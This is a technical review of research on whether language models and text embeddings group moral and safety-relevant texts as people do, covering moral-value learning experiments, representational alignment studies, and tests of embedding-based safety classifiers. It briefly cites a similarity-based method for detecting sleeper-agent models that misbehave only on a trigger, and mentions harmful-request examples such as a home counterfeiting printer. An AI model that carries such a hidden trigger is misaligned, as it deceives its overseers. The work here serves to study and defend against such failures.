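Wynn and colleagues measure the student's error against the prediction it would have made using the teacher's similarities, rather than against the teacher's actual rating. If people call two actions similar because both involve sweets, a student that departs from their similarities might predict their moral ratings better. The derivation makes the hypothesis plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

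### Fifty actions, twenty models

Wynn and colleagues began with simulations. They computed the similarities between actions from the actions' moral scores, then corrupted some of those similarities. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between a learner's similarities and the uncorrupted ones. Over more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, alignment correlated with average reward at 0.65 to 0.75 and with immoral choices at −0.70 to −0.80. These results were almost guaranteed, because similarity in the simulations depended only on the value to be learned. A more informative result is that learners with badly corrupted similarities did worse than a learner that ignored similarity.

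For the main experiment, the researchers rewrote 50 situations from a justice dataset as short actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride, and paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were from 0 to 100, giving about 23 ratings per pair. Another 200 rated the actions on ten values, with 20 people per value.

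The similarities for sixteen embedding models came from the distances between their vectors. Those for four OpenAI GPT models came from their answers to a prompt asking how related two actions were. This differs slightly from the question people answered, since actions such as stealing sweets and buying sweets can be closely related without being obviously similar.

All 20 models agreed with people only modestly. GPT-4 had the highest correlation, 0.40, the best embedding model reached 0.32, and the lowest score was 0.06. Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain this. Even if a single rater's reliability were as low as 0.1, the reliability ceiling for 23 raters would be 0.85. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't estimate what current models can do. The invented topic embedding scored higher than all of them, at 0.43, but its six pairs are far too few for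 a serious comparison.

The researchers then gave each model's similarities to a simple learning algorithm. In the learning phase it could choose among 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps it saw ten of them, picked one and received a reward close to the average human rating. In the generalisation phase it chose among the other 25 actions and learned nothing further. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the action below 50. Wynn and colleagues ran this 100 times per model and correlated the results with the model's alignment with people:

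| Value | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
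| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten values, the pattern on new actions matches the theory's prediction. For morality, the pattern is even stronger (0.77 for reward and −0.77 for bad choices) when alignment is computed only from pairs of one old and one new action. This fits the claim that errors in K\* matter most.

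The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, learners with better-aligned similarities tended to make slightly more bad choices during learning. Wynn and colleagues found that these learners chose more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near 0. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means that their own measure of safe exploration, the count of bad choices, was misleading for these four values.

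Difficulty is the exception on new actions. The researchers suggest that how hard an action is depends on the person, so the ratings don't reflect a shared human representation. Their control experiment fits this explanation poorly, because a learner that used the human similarities scored 66 for difficulty on new actions, against 43 for a learner that used text length. The human similarities therefore seem to contain some information about difficulty. Another possible explanation is that the models that agree best with people overall do so on features unrelated to difficulty.

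The reported p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence. Nearly all the correlations, including a correlation of only 0.13, have p-values below 0.0001. A correlation that small needs about 900 data points to reach that level, so the analysis must have counted individual runs as separate data points. But the 100 runs of each model share a single alignment score, and there were only 20 models, several of them closely related. With 20 independent data points, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. None of the learning-phase correlations in the table exceeds that threshold. On new actions, the correlations for morality do, but those for fairness and enjoyability don't. Averaging over each model's runs would remove noise and might raise the correlations.

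### What the text-length control rules out

To test whether human similarities help with any learning task, Wynn and colleagues used a reward that depended only on the number of characters in an action's description, and similarities based on the same count. During learning, the learner with length similarities scored 80 points on the length task, and the learner with human similarities scored 70. On the morality task, the learner with human similarities did better, scoring 80 points against 44 for the learner with length similarities. It also made 38 bad choices in 1,000 steps, compared with 594 for the learner with length similarities.

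The result was less clear-cut on new actions. The human similarities still led to far fewer bad choices on morality, 18 against 438, but they also scored slightly higher on the length task itself, with 48 points against 44. Wynn and colleagues attribute the length result to the length similarities being very sensitive to how the actions were split.

In the control, human similarities beat similarities based on length, an irrelevant feature that is easy to beat. Topic is the irrelevant feature most likely to produce a misleading score, but the study did not test similarities based on topic alone. Testing one learner with those similarities and another with similarities based only on wrongness would show which part of the human judgements accounts for their advantage.

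A supplementary experiment is stronger in one respect, because differences between model families cannot explain its result. The researchers changed only the similarities, mixing each model's with the human ones in increasing proportions, and performance improved for every model. The experiment still doesn't isolate wrongness from everything else that people consider when they compare actions. It also didn't change a network's own representation, as training a model to match human moral categories would.

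Alignment had almost no effect in chat models that played the game directly, by reading past rewards and naming their next choice. Across nine of these models, alignment correlated at 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement. The models had already learned which of the 50 actions people disapprove of, so the similarity structure affected their choices much less than it affected those of a learner that started from nothing.

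### Which kinds of training raise agreement

Later work covers many more models, but the items are mostly plain words. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with people on 128 objects such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". The human data were 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, who saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Each model answered about 35,000 questions of the form "which of these two is most similar to the third?" The researchers turned each set of answers into a 30-dimensional map, with objects close together if they were often judged similar. They rotated and scaled each model's map to fit the human one and measured how much of the human map it explained.

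Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. Its regression coefficient was 0.13, compared with about 0.05 for the width of the internal layers and 0.04 for the length of text a model can process. Larger models also agreed more with people (a correlation of 0.45), but size added nothing once the regression included the other factors. Training on images as well as text was associated with lower agreement. Instruction tuning was again a strong predictor when the researchers repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words.

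These maps come from models' answers rather than their hidden states, and a model without instruction tuning may contain the right similarity structure but still answer the question badly. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) separated what a model represents from how well it answers, using 32 language models and 2,539 word triplets, each with at least 17 human judgements. For each triplet, the study took the word whose hidden state had the higher cosine similarity to that of the anchor word as the model's choice, and compared it with the human majority.

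In some families, instruction tuning changed the hidden states themselves. Agreement rose from about 0.66 to 0.79 for the Qwen-2.5 models and from 0.59 to 0.78 for Minitron-4B. Other models already had high agreement and barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.81 to 0.82, and the small OpenELM models stayed at around 0.8. The smallest models scored lower on their answers than on their hidden states. For example, the instruction-tuned Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 0.44 on its answers and 0.80 on its hidden states. Part of the advantage that Studdiford and colleagues found is therefore probably better answering, and part is a change in the representation.

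The best models in this test matched the human majority 82 percent of the time, as often as the average person did. A model that had fully learned the consensus would score 100 percent, so these models had not fully learned it. Linhardt and colleagues also report each model's score at its best layer, which they chose using the same triplets, and this raises the scores a little.

Neither study shows that more capable models are more human-like in general. Studdiford and colleagues found that several open models with much lower benchmark scores agreed with people better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well. Much of how people judge similarity between common objects can evidently be learned from which words appear together, so object words are an easy test.

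*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on instruction tuning. The researchers tested how well models predict the responses of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, predicted people better than their instruction-tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was small, 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

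The two results come from different measures. Binz and colleagues scored the probability a model gave to each person's actual response, including mistakes and personal quirks. Similarity studies average over people, which removes that variation. Instruction tuning could both sharpen the categories people share and make a model worse at predicting an individual's errors. Safety distinctions that people share appear in averages, so the similarity studies are more relevant here, but the result of Binz and colleagues matters to a developer who wants a model to simulate the spread of human opinion.

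For embedding models, the type of training pair appears to matter. Among the models that Wynn and colleagues tested, the four trained on paraphrases had correlations of 0.26 to 0.32 with human similarity judgments, compared with 0.06 to 0.20 for the three trained to match questions with answers. The reason may be that paraphrases have to share a meaning, whereas a question and its answer only share a topic. This comparison can't establish that the training pairs caused the difference, because it covers only seven models and they also differ in other ways, but a later study of policy statements also suggests that the type of pair matters.

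### Statements about policy and AI harms

*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) is the recent study closest to safety material. Experts arranged 20 statements at a time on a flat surface, placing similar ones close together. Six experts in Denmark arranged statements on welfare policy and on the difficulties of using AI responsibly, and six doctoral students arranged descriptions of US government AI projects. For every set of three statements, the researchers then checked which of two was closer to the third in each expert's arrangement and in each of 32 embedding models.

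On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the best models fell short of the experts' agreement with one another by 18 points on welfare, 27 on responsible AI and 16 on government projects. The best model overall was a paraphrase-trained encoder that ranked only 14th on the Danish part of a standard embedding leaderboard. The leaderboard's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking by agreement with experts, so it gives developers only limited guidance in choosing an encoder.

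The errors are more interesting than the size of the gap. Experts put a complaint about heavy central regulation close to a complaint that the Budget Law takes too long to revise, because both blame the same institutions. The best model put the complaint about regulation closer to a statement about social inequality. In the AI statements, experts separated deliberate manipulation, systematic bias and the difficulty of checking facts, which have different causes and call for different responses. The model grouped them together because they share the vocabulary of AI harm. This is the same topic error as in the invented example, but in real embeddings of text about harms.

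Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether encoders match experts less well because they give each statement one fixed vector, while experts arrange each statement in the context of the other 19. They fitted a single fixed map to the experts' pooled arrangements, and it beat the best embedding models by 14 to 30 points, so fixed positions can capture much more of the experts' grouping than the encoders do. However, the map had an advantage because it was fitted to the same experts' data, and each panel had only six members. Five of the six Danish experts worked at the same think tank, so the results describe how one professional community groups statements.

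### Do distances show where people disagree?

A useful representation would also show which comparisons are close calls. If people split evenly over whether theft is more like fraud or more like vandalism, the two similarities should be nearly equal. Rystrøm and colleagues found this property in human arrangements, where experts agreed more when the difference in distance was larger. Agreement reached about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, when one statement was more than about three times as far from the anchor as the other.

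Distances between a model's hidden states only weakly reflect how much people disagree. For each word triplet, Linhardt and colleagues computed how clearly the hidden states favoured one word, and correlated this with the size of the human majority. The correlation stayed below 0.4 for every model and was no higher in larger models. Models that matched the majority's choice more often also reflected disagreement better, but even the best of them predicted it poorly. A filter that sends cases to a reviewer only when the difference in similarity is narrow would therefore miss many that people dispute.

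Disagreement between people also makes the scores hard to interpret. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair was more alike. Seven text embedding models matched the human choices in 57 to 69 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The study doesn't establish how high a text model could have scored. When exactly two people had judged the same comparison, they agreed only 53 percent of the time, but that figure can't be used as the ceiling for text models because most of those comparisons mixed images with words. The text comparisons had about nine judgements each.

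A simple remedy is to measure the ceiling, meaning how well people agree with each other, on the same items. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this by randomly dividing the human raters into two groups and comparing the groups' similarity structures. It also compares average ratings separately from how sentences relate to each other. The order of harms and their similarity likewise have to be tested separately.

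### Similarities that predict what training changes

Wynn and colleagues wanted similarity to predict how a learner would generalise. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that idea on current language models in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They then measured how much each training run changed the model's adherence to 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. A good representation should place two values close together if training on one also strengthens the other.

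Embeddings of the values' written descriptions were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. The same sentence encoder did much better on examples of behaviour. For each prompt, the researchers embedded a response that followed the value and one that opposed it, then subtracted one vector from the other. The subtraction cancels most of what the two responses share, including their topic, which may be why it helps. The best methods based on the models' internal states reached 0.45. The highest possible score was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect another more than the reverse.

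These results support half of Wynn and colleagues' case. Similarity between values does predict generalisation when it is measured from how a model represents behaviour rather than how a text describes it. But Liu and colleagues collected no human similarities, so they didn't test whether human-like grouping helps. The similarities between values were closely correlated across the eight model and training combinations, averaging 0.84, but this doesn't show that they match people's.

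### What general concepts leave open

None of these comparisons asked people which harmful requests or replies are alike. The large ones use objects, emotion words and random vocabulary. The 50 actions in Wynn and colleagues' study are mostly petty demands and refusals, and none involve weapons, poisons or self-harm. The finding that instruction tuning raises agreement with people therefore may not carry over to safety. Grouping words like "lion" and "banjo" by topic gives nearly the same result as grouping them as people do. Stealing sweets and buying them share a topic, but people group them separately, and scores on object words don't show whether a model does the same.

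It is also unknown how people would answer. If asked only how similar two actions are, a person could reasonably say that stealing sweets is quite similar to buying them, since both involve a child and sweets. Wynn and colleagues did not specify the basis of comparison, so their human similarity judgments probably reflect topic, wrongness and other features in unknown proportions. A study of shared safety structure would have to ask people how similar two harms are in what makes them harmful, and include both acceptable and wrong actions on each topic, as the four invented actions do. It could then measure a model's agreement with people separately for pairs that share a topic, pairs that share a moral verdict and pairs that share neither.

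## Controlled tests of general text embeddings

Comparisons with human similarity judgments rarely vary the moral verdict while keeping the topic fixed, so a model can score well on them by encoding topic. Labelled safety data allow a stricter test because many of the questions have both a safe and an unsafe answer. If an ordinary embedding separates the safe answer from the unsafe answer to the same question, the question's topic can't explain the separation.

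### How far topic and wording go on their own

Vocabulary alone predicts many safety labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, gave a simple classifier only weighted counts of the words and two-word phrases in each text. Its AUC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets. A representation that scores 0.9 on one of these datasets may contain nothing about safety beyond the words people use in risky requests.

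Wu and Wei therefore built their own data from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request is for a home printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is about stage money. Even this method leaves cues to the label. The language model Claude wrote about 520,000 such pairs while a program tracked words that kept appearing on one side only. When the writing was finished, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. A round of corrections still left a surplus of 7,377.

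The question is another strong cue. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) classified BeaverTails items from their questions alone and concluded that questions carry substantial safety-relevant information, although answers worked better. But a BeaverTails label describes the answer, and the question can predict it because some questions usually get unsafe answers. Kadadekar measured this cue in ordinary embeddings and found that readouts of the question alone reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

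Pooling several datasets adds a further cue, the source of each text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that every representation it tested could be used to predict which dataset a prompt came from. About 9 percent of the length of the safety classifier's direction lay in the part of the space that predicts the dataset, compared with 0.4 percent for a random part of the same size. Datasets that contain only malicious or only benign prompts contributed most of the shortcuts.

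Uncontrolled tests can also make embeddings look worse than they are. In *ATEB*, Han, Palma Gomez and colleagues (2025) framed safety classification as retrieval, so a general embedding model had to find the right label for a question and its answer. Two models chose the right label for 55.9 and 54.7 percent of BeaverTails items, where guessing gives 50 percent, and both scored exactly 50 percent on a second dataset of harmless and harmful responses. Yet Kadadekar's readouts ranked BeaverTails items fairly well from the question alone. Retrieval mostly reflects what is prominent in an embedding, so a fair test has to compare several readouts on the same embeddings.

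### Two answers to one question

Kadadekar ran such a comparison with the question held fixed. The BeaverTails test used only questions that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, which gave 1,868 test answers. The PKU-SafeRLHF test used 1,743 pairs, each with one answer labelled safe and one labelled unsafe for the same question. People labelled both datasets, with suggestions from GPT-4 for PKU-SafeRLHF. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

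The four encoders were frozen, so their weights did not change during the study. Two were the widely used sentence encoders MiniLM and mpnet. For the other two, Kadadekar averaged the final hidden states of small Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each encoder received only the answer.

The simplest score is the cosine similarity between an answer and the average safe answer (the safe prototype). Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed this kind of score in 2025 to detect sleeper agents, models that behave badly only when a trigger appears. The score is attractive because it needs no unsafe examples. Kadadekar compared it with the direction from the average unsafe answer to the average safe one, and with a linear classifier fitted to all the labels. The table gives the range of AUC across the four encoders.

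| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 |
| Question only | 0.522–0.548 | 0.500 |
| Refusal phrase at the start | 0.523 | 0.513 |
| Length of the answer | 0.529 | 0.595 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 |
| Linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 |

The safe prototype did little better than guessing on BeaverTails and no better than guessing on PKU-SafeRLHF. It did worse than a classifier that used only features such as length, punctuation, capital letters and lists. On the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, MiniLM's prototype ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one 48.3 percent of the time, and mpnet's only 40.9 percent.

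With the same embeddings, the difference between the two averages still scored above chance for every encoder, and it was right 73.1 percent of the time on the MiniLM pairs. The linear classifier did better. General embeddings therefore carry some of the distinction between safe and unsafe answers to the same question, but similarity to safe answers doesn't recover it.

Part of that signal may still be style. An embedding also reflects a text's length and layout, and for MiniLM the difference direction beat the style classifier by only 0.03 on both datasets. Kadadekar compared the two scores, which doesn't show how much the embedding adds beyond style. The style classifier's twelve features are unlikely to explain the best linear result, 0.843 against 0.640, but they don't cover tone or hedging. Refusals explain very little of the signal. Only 5.1 percent of the safe test answers in BeaverTails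 and 3.2 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF opened with one, and removing them changed the AUC of the prototype and the difference direction by at most 0.015.

Adding the question to each answer before encoding lowered the score of a closely related readout for all four encoders on both datasets, for example from 0.699 to 0.630 for mpnet on PKU-SafeRLHF. This happened even though an answer such as "Yes, that's fine" means nothing without its question. A likely reason is that the shared question takes up part of a fixed-length vector and makes the two answers' vectors more alike.

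### Why safe examples can't fix the direction

An unsafe answer can be more similar to the safe average than a typical safe answer is. In Kadadekar's analysis every embedding has length 1, so the average of several different embeddings is shorter than 1. Suppose the safe answers average (0.60, 0.10) and the unsafe ones (0.70, −0.05). The safe average has length √0.37, or about 0.608. Projecting each average on the safe average gives the expected prototype score of each group:

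safe: (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.608 = 0.608

unsafe: (0.70 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.10) / 0.608 = 0.682

The gap is −0.07, so unsafe answers score higher on average for "similarity to safe". In general, with μₛ for the safe average and μᵤ for the unsafe one, the gap is

(‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ · μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖

and it is negative whenever the unsafe average extends further along the safe axis than the safe average does.

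The difference direction is (0.60, 0.10) − (0.70, −0.05) = (−0.10, 0.15). The safe average scores −0.045 on it and the unsafe average scores −0.0775, so the safe average ranks higher. The gap between the two scores, 0.0325, equals the squared length of the difference, ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², so it can't be negative, though individual answers may still fall on the wrong side.

More safe examples would not help the prototype. If the unsafe average were (0.50, −0.05) instead, the gap would be +0.12, even with the same safe answers. Kadadekar proved this for any set of safe embeddings whose average has a length a between 0 and 1. Suppose all unsafe embeddings sit at two opposite points, one at distance 1 along the safe axis and the other at distance 1 in the reverse direction. Changing the share at each point can put the unsafe average anywhere between 0 and 1 on the axis. The gap is positive if that average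 lies below a and negative if it lies above a. The safe data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the sign of the gap.

The invented averages have a cosine similarity of 0.97, within the range of 0.947 to 0.999 found between the safe and unsafe averages in the two human-labelled datasets. The formula describes averages, while AUC depends on every individual score, so the two can disagree. The sign of the gap matched whether the AUC was above or below 0.5 in 10 of 12 combinations of encoder and dataset, which included a third dataset.

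The argument applies to scores based on similarity to a single average. A detector that models the full distribution of safe answers and flags unusual ones instead assumes that unsafe answers are of a rare kind, which Kadadekar did not test. The prototype can also work when unsafe replies are about different subjects from safe ones, as in the sleeper-agent study. But such a filter would block by subject, so it would tend to reject a sound warning about a subject it had learned to block.

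A mixture of unlabelled answers can replace the unsafe average in theory. If a share π of the mixture is unsafe and its average is μₘ, then

μₛ − μₘ = π(μₛ − μᵤ)

which has the right direction but is shorter. With unlabelled samples that were about half unsafe, this reached 0.581 to 0.609 on BeaverTails and 0.623 to 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF. With 5 percent unsafe it fell to between 0.48 and 0.53 on both, because the signal shrank to about a tenth while the accidental differences between two samples of safe answers stayed the same size. Just 105 labelled unsafe answers from other BeaverTails questions gave 0.571 to 0.612. A developer whose traffic contains few unsafe replies therefore needs some labelled ones.

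### What the signal is worth

An AUC of 0.7 is of limited use for filtering answers. Kadadekar set cut-offs that let through 5 percent of the unsafe answers in a validation set, then counted how many safe test answers passed. A random score would pass about 5 percent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the difference direction passed 15 to 26 percent, against 4 to 6 percent for the prototype. On BeaverTails, it passed 7 to 10 percent, against 4 to 8 percent for the prototype, so a filter built this way would block at least 90 percent of the safe answers.

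Wrong labels lower these scores by an unknown amount. If BeaverTails workers make independent errors at the same rate, their 81.68 percent agreement implies that about 10 percent of labels are wrong, and even a perfect classifier would reach an AUC of only about 0.90. Selecting questions with both safe and unsafe answers probably makes this worse. With 10 percent errors, about a third of questions whose four answers are all unsafe would enter the matched set because a worker mislabelled an answer. Having several people relabel the matched answers would show how much of the low score on BeaverTails is due to the encoders.

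The direction carries over between datasets. When fitted on BeaverTails and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 0.648 to 0.698. When fitted on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on BeaverTails, it scored 0.608 to 0.641, slightly better for every encoder than the direction fitted on BeaverTails itself. This is evidence that the direction reflects something common to both datasets rather than a quirk of one, although the same research group made both and used similar rules.

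Kadadekar also tested answers from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset with labels from several sources, using only those labelled by a jury of language models. The scores were more extreme. The prototype was clearly inverted, scoring 0.358 to 0.405, while the difference direction scored 0.754 to 0.793 and the linear classifier 0.818 to 0.857. These scores are weaker evidence about human distinctions because no person supplied the labels. The answers also came from different questions, and the question alone scored 0.621 to 0.649. The difference direction from Aegis scored only 0.532 to 0.579 on the human-labelled datasets, so much of what it detects is probably specific to Aegis. Reversing the prototype's sign would bring its score above chance here but below chance on BeaverTails.

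### The same words with the opposite stance

Matching the questions controls the topic but not the wording, since two answers to one question can use very different words. Blair and colleagues also controlled the wording, in a study of political and social opinions rather than safety. They asked whether people would endorse statements close to their own text.

The study began with 11 datasets in which 1,462 people had written their own views and voted on or rated other statements. An encoder was correct if it placed a statement the person preferred closer to their text than one they liked less. Across 25 off-the-shelf encoders, accuracy ranged from 52.7 to 65.2 percent, where guessing gives 50. In the datasets with yes/no votes, people approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. Cosine similarity therefore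 predicts approval somewhat, but people who share an opinion often also share vocabulary, and either could explain the result.

To separate the two, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' texts into 875 hard triplets. Each consists of an anchor, a match with the same stance in other words, and a distractor with similar words and the opposite stance. They split the embedding space into a preference part, which carries the stance, and a nuisance part, which carries everything else. For an anchor a, a match p and a distractor n, the cosine margin then splits exactly into two terms:

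cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

Δ_S comes from the preference part and Δ_T from the nuisance part. In the toy model's bathroom example, the anchor is the warning (10, 4, 1), the match is the reworded warning (6, 8, 1) and the distractor is the go-ahead (10, 4, −1). Only the last number carries the advice. With the vectors scaled to length 1, Δ_S is +0.018 and Δ_T is −0.145, so the margin is −0.127 and the go-ahead is closer to the anchor than the reworded warning is. The advice favours the reworded warning, but the effect of the wording is about eight times as large and favours the go-ahead.

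Real encoders failed in the same way. The table also shows accuracy after retraining that Blair and colleagues designed to correct the problem. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Real opinions | Hard triplets | Real opinions, retrained | Hard triplets, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
| mpnet | 57.8 | 8.2 | 58.6 | 27.4 |
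| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 | 61.1 | 32.8 |

BGE-large's accuracy of 6.3 percent means that it placed the reversed statement closer than the restatement in nearly 94 percent of the triplets. Blair and colleagues infer that cosine similarity succeeds on real opinions almost entirely because of nuisance features. The data support a weaker claim, that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict as strongly as possible, as they do in hard triplets. When two real statements are about equally close in wording, the preference part could still determine which ranks higher.

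### Training on the conflict

The remedy is to give the nuisance part less weight. If λ is that weight, ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1 and the margin becomes Δ_S + λΔ_T. In the toy example the ranking becomes correct once λ falls below about 0.12. Blair and colleagues measured how badly a score does by its average loss, which is small when the match wins by a wide margin:

R(λ) = average of log(1 + e^−(Δ_S + λΔ_T))

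They proved that R(λ) is lower than R(1) whenever 0 ≤ λ < 1, provided that the average of Δ_T is zero or negative in every group of triplets with the same preference parts, and negative in some of those groups. This means that wording must not favour the match on average, whatever the stances are.

The proof uses the slope of R. At λ = 0, each triplet contributes −wΔ_T to the slope, where w is positive and depends only on the preference parts. Under the condition, the average contribution is positive, so R is rising at λ = 0. The loss is also convex, so its slope never decreases as λ grows, and R keeps rising until λ = 1. In the toy example, the loss is 0.68 at λ = 0 and 0.76 at λ = 1.

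The theorem applies only to hard triplets. In real opinions, wording often agrees with stance, so reducing the weight on wording could make predictions worse. A positive slope at 0 also means that a slightly negative weight would do even better on hard triplets, but it would reward statements just for being worded differently. Blair and colleagues stopped training early to avoid this. The method therefore still had to be tested on real opinions.

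Retraining Sentence-T5-XL on 750 synthetic triplets about political and social issues, none of them from the test datasets, raised its accuracy on real opinions by 3.4 points. The other three encoders gained 0.8 to 2.6 points. These gains were much smaller than those on hard triplets, but after retraining, mpnet and BGE-large still preferred the distractor in about 70 percent of hard triplets.

Further experiments tested what caused the gains. Training on triplets in which wording agreed with stance also raised Sentence-T5-XL's accuracy on hard triplets, to 71.1 percent, although these triplets violate the theorem's condition. But it lowered accuracy on real opinions to 64.3 percent, while training on triplets in which wording conflicted with stance raised it to 68.5 percent. When Blair and colleagues tuned the training settings on a separate set of triplets in which wording agreed with stance,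 accuracy reached 67.0 percent on real opinions and 59.3 percent on hard triplets. Training on opposing stances thus seems to help on both tests, but it helps more when wording conflicts with stance. Training on triplets written by Claude gave 80.3 percent accuracy on GPT-4o's test triplets, so the encoder did not merely learn GPT-4o's writing habits.

In a different experiment, Blair and colleagues kept Sentence-T5-XL frozen. For each topic, they used participants' votes to fit a linear map from the embedding to 20 numbers, then measured distances between the mapped statements. Accuracy rose to 77.6 percent on real opinions and 81.1 percent on hard triplets, although the training data contained no hard triplets. The frozen embedding therefore already contained the stance, but cosine similarity made little use of it. The figure for real opinions may be somewhat inflated, since training and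 test participants voted on the same pools of statements and the map could learn which ones are popular. Popularity can't explain the result on hard triplets, because their statements were newly written. Fitting the map to the retrained encoder instead gave 78.0 percent on real opinions and 87.4 percent on hard triplets.

When researchers know the nuisance, they can also remove it directly. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) took embeddings of texts from different sources, such as tweets and US congressional bills, and removed the part that predicts the source. Clustering and search results then matched the content more closely. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) achieved much of the same improvement without labels for the nuisance. Removal is riskier in safety data because topic and safety are correlated, so erasing one could erase part of the other.

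### From opinions to safety

The percentages from Blair and colleagues don't directly measure safety, but the same mechanism probably applies to safety distinctions too. Both studies tested the mpnet encoder. It placed the reversed opinion closer than the restatement in over 90 percent of hard triplets, yet a linear classifier on its embeddings distinguished safe from unsafe PKU-SafeRLHF answers with an AUC of 0.775. We would expect these results if general encoders retain a text's stance or advice but that information has little effect on the distances between embeddings.

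Safety could also be easier to read out than opinions. People hold opposing opinions, so the opinion studies had to compare each statement with a particular person's text. Shared safety structure is the same for everyone, so one direction could be enough for the safe/unsafe label. We therefore can't infer how many numbers safety requires from the 20 that worked for opinions, particularly if a representation also has to carry severity and the kind of harm.

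Researchers could build hard triplets for safety from existing labelling rules. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese question-and-answer benchmark, labels a faithful translation or paraphrase of harmful content as unsafe, so either could serve as the match for the original. It can label the same content as safe when the answer clearly presents it for criticism or risk analysis, so that version could serve as the distractor. The benchmark also marks answers as "disputed" when annotators can't settle on a label, and a test of shared distinctions should leave those out or report them separately.

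### Visible clusters among replies to one prompt

Some plots seem to contradict these results. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) plotted 1,024 replies from Llama-2-13B-Chat to each of several risky prompts. It averaged the model's final hidden states over each reply and reduced the result to two dimensions. For most prompts, the unsafe replies formed compact clusters, largely apart from the safe ones. The topic was fixed, as in Kadadekar's test, but the separation looked far clearer.

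The main difference is what counted as a safe reply. Llama's safe replies were mostly refusals, which tend to be short and similar whatever the question, while unsafe replies give instructions. The two differ in length, layout and vocabulary as well as safety, so they would separate even in an embedding with no information about harm. But in Kadadekar's data, at most about 5 percent of the safe answers opened with a refusal. For the question about bleach and ammonia, "I can't help with that" could appear far from both substantive replies in a plot even if the warning and the go-ahead were right beside each other.

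Separating safe from unsafe replies to one prompt is also easier than finding a direction that works for all prompts, since the direction from unsafe to safe could differ between prompts. Kadadekar tested this by computing that direction for each training question and averaging the results. On new questions, the average direction reached 0.614 to 0.636 on BeaverTails and 0.667 to 0.743 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the directions are partly shared but far from identical. The plots give no comparable figure. Methods that flatten hidden states to two dimensions mainly preserve which points are neighbours and can make the gaps between groups look wider than they are.

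The findings therefore don't conflict. The plots are good evidence that hidden states separate refusing from complying, but weak evidence that they separate safe advice from dangerous advice. Hajra and colleagues noticed some overlap between safe and unsafe replies and suggested that better embeddings would reduce it. But the overlap may contain the safe replies that answer the question rather than refuse. Removing the refusals and computing the AUC for the remaining replies to each prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

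## Benchmark tests of encoders and classifiers trained for safety

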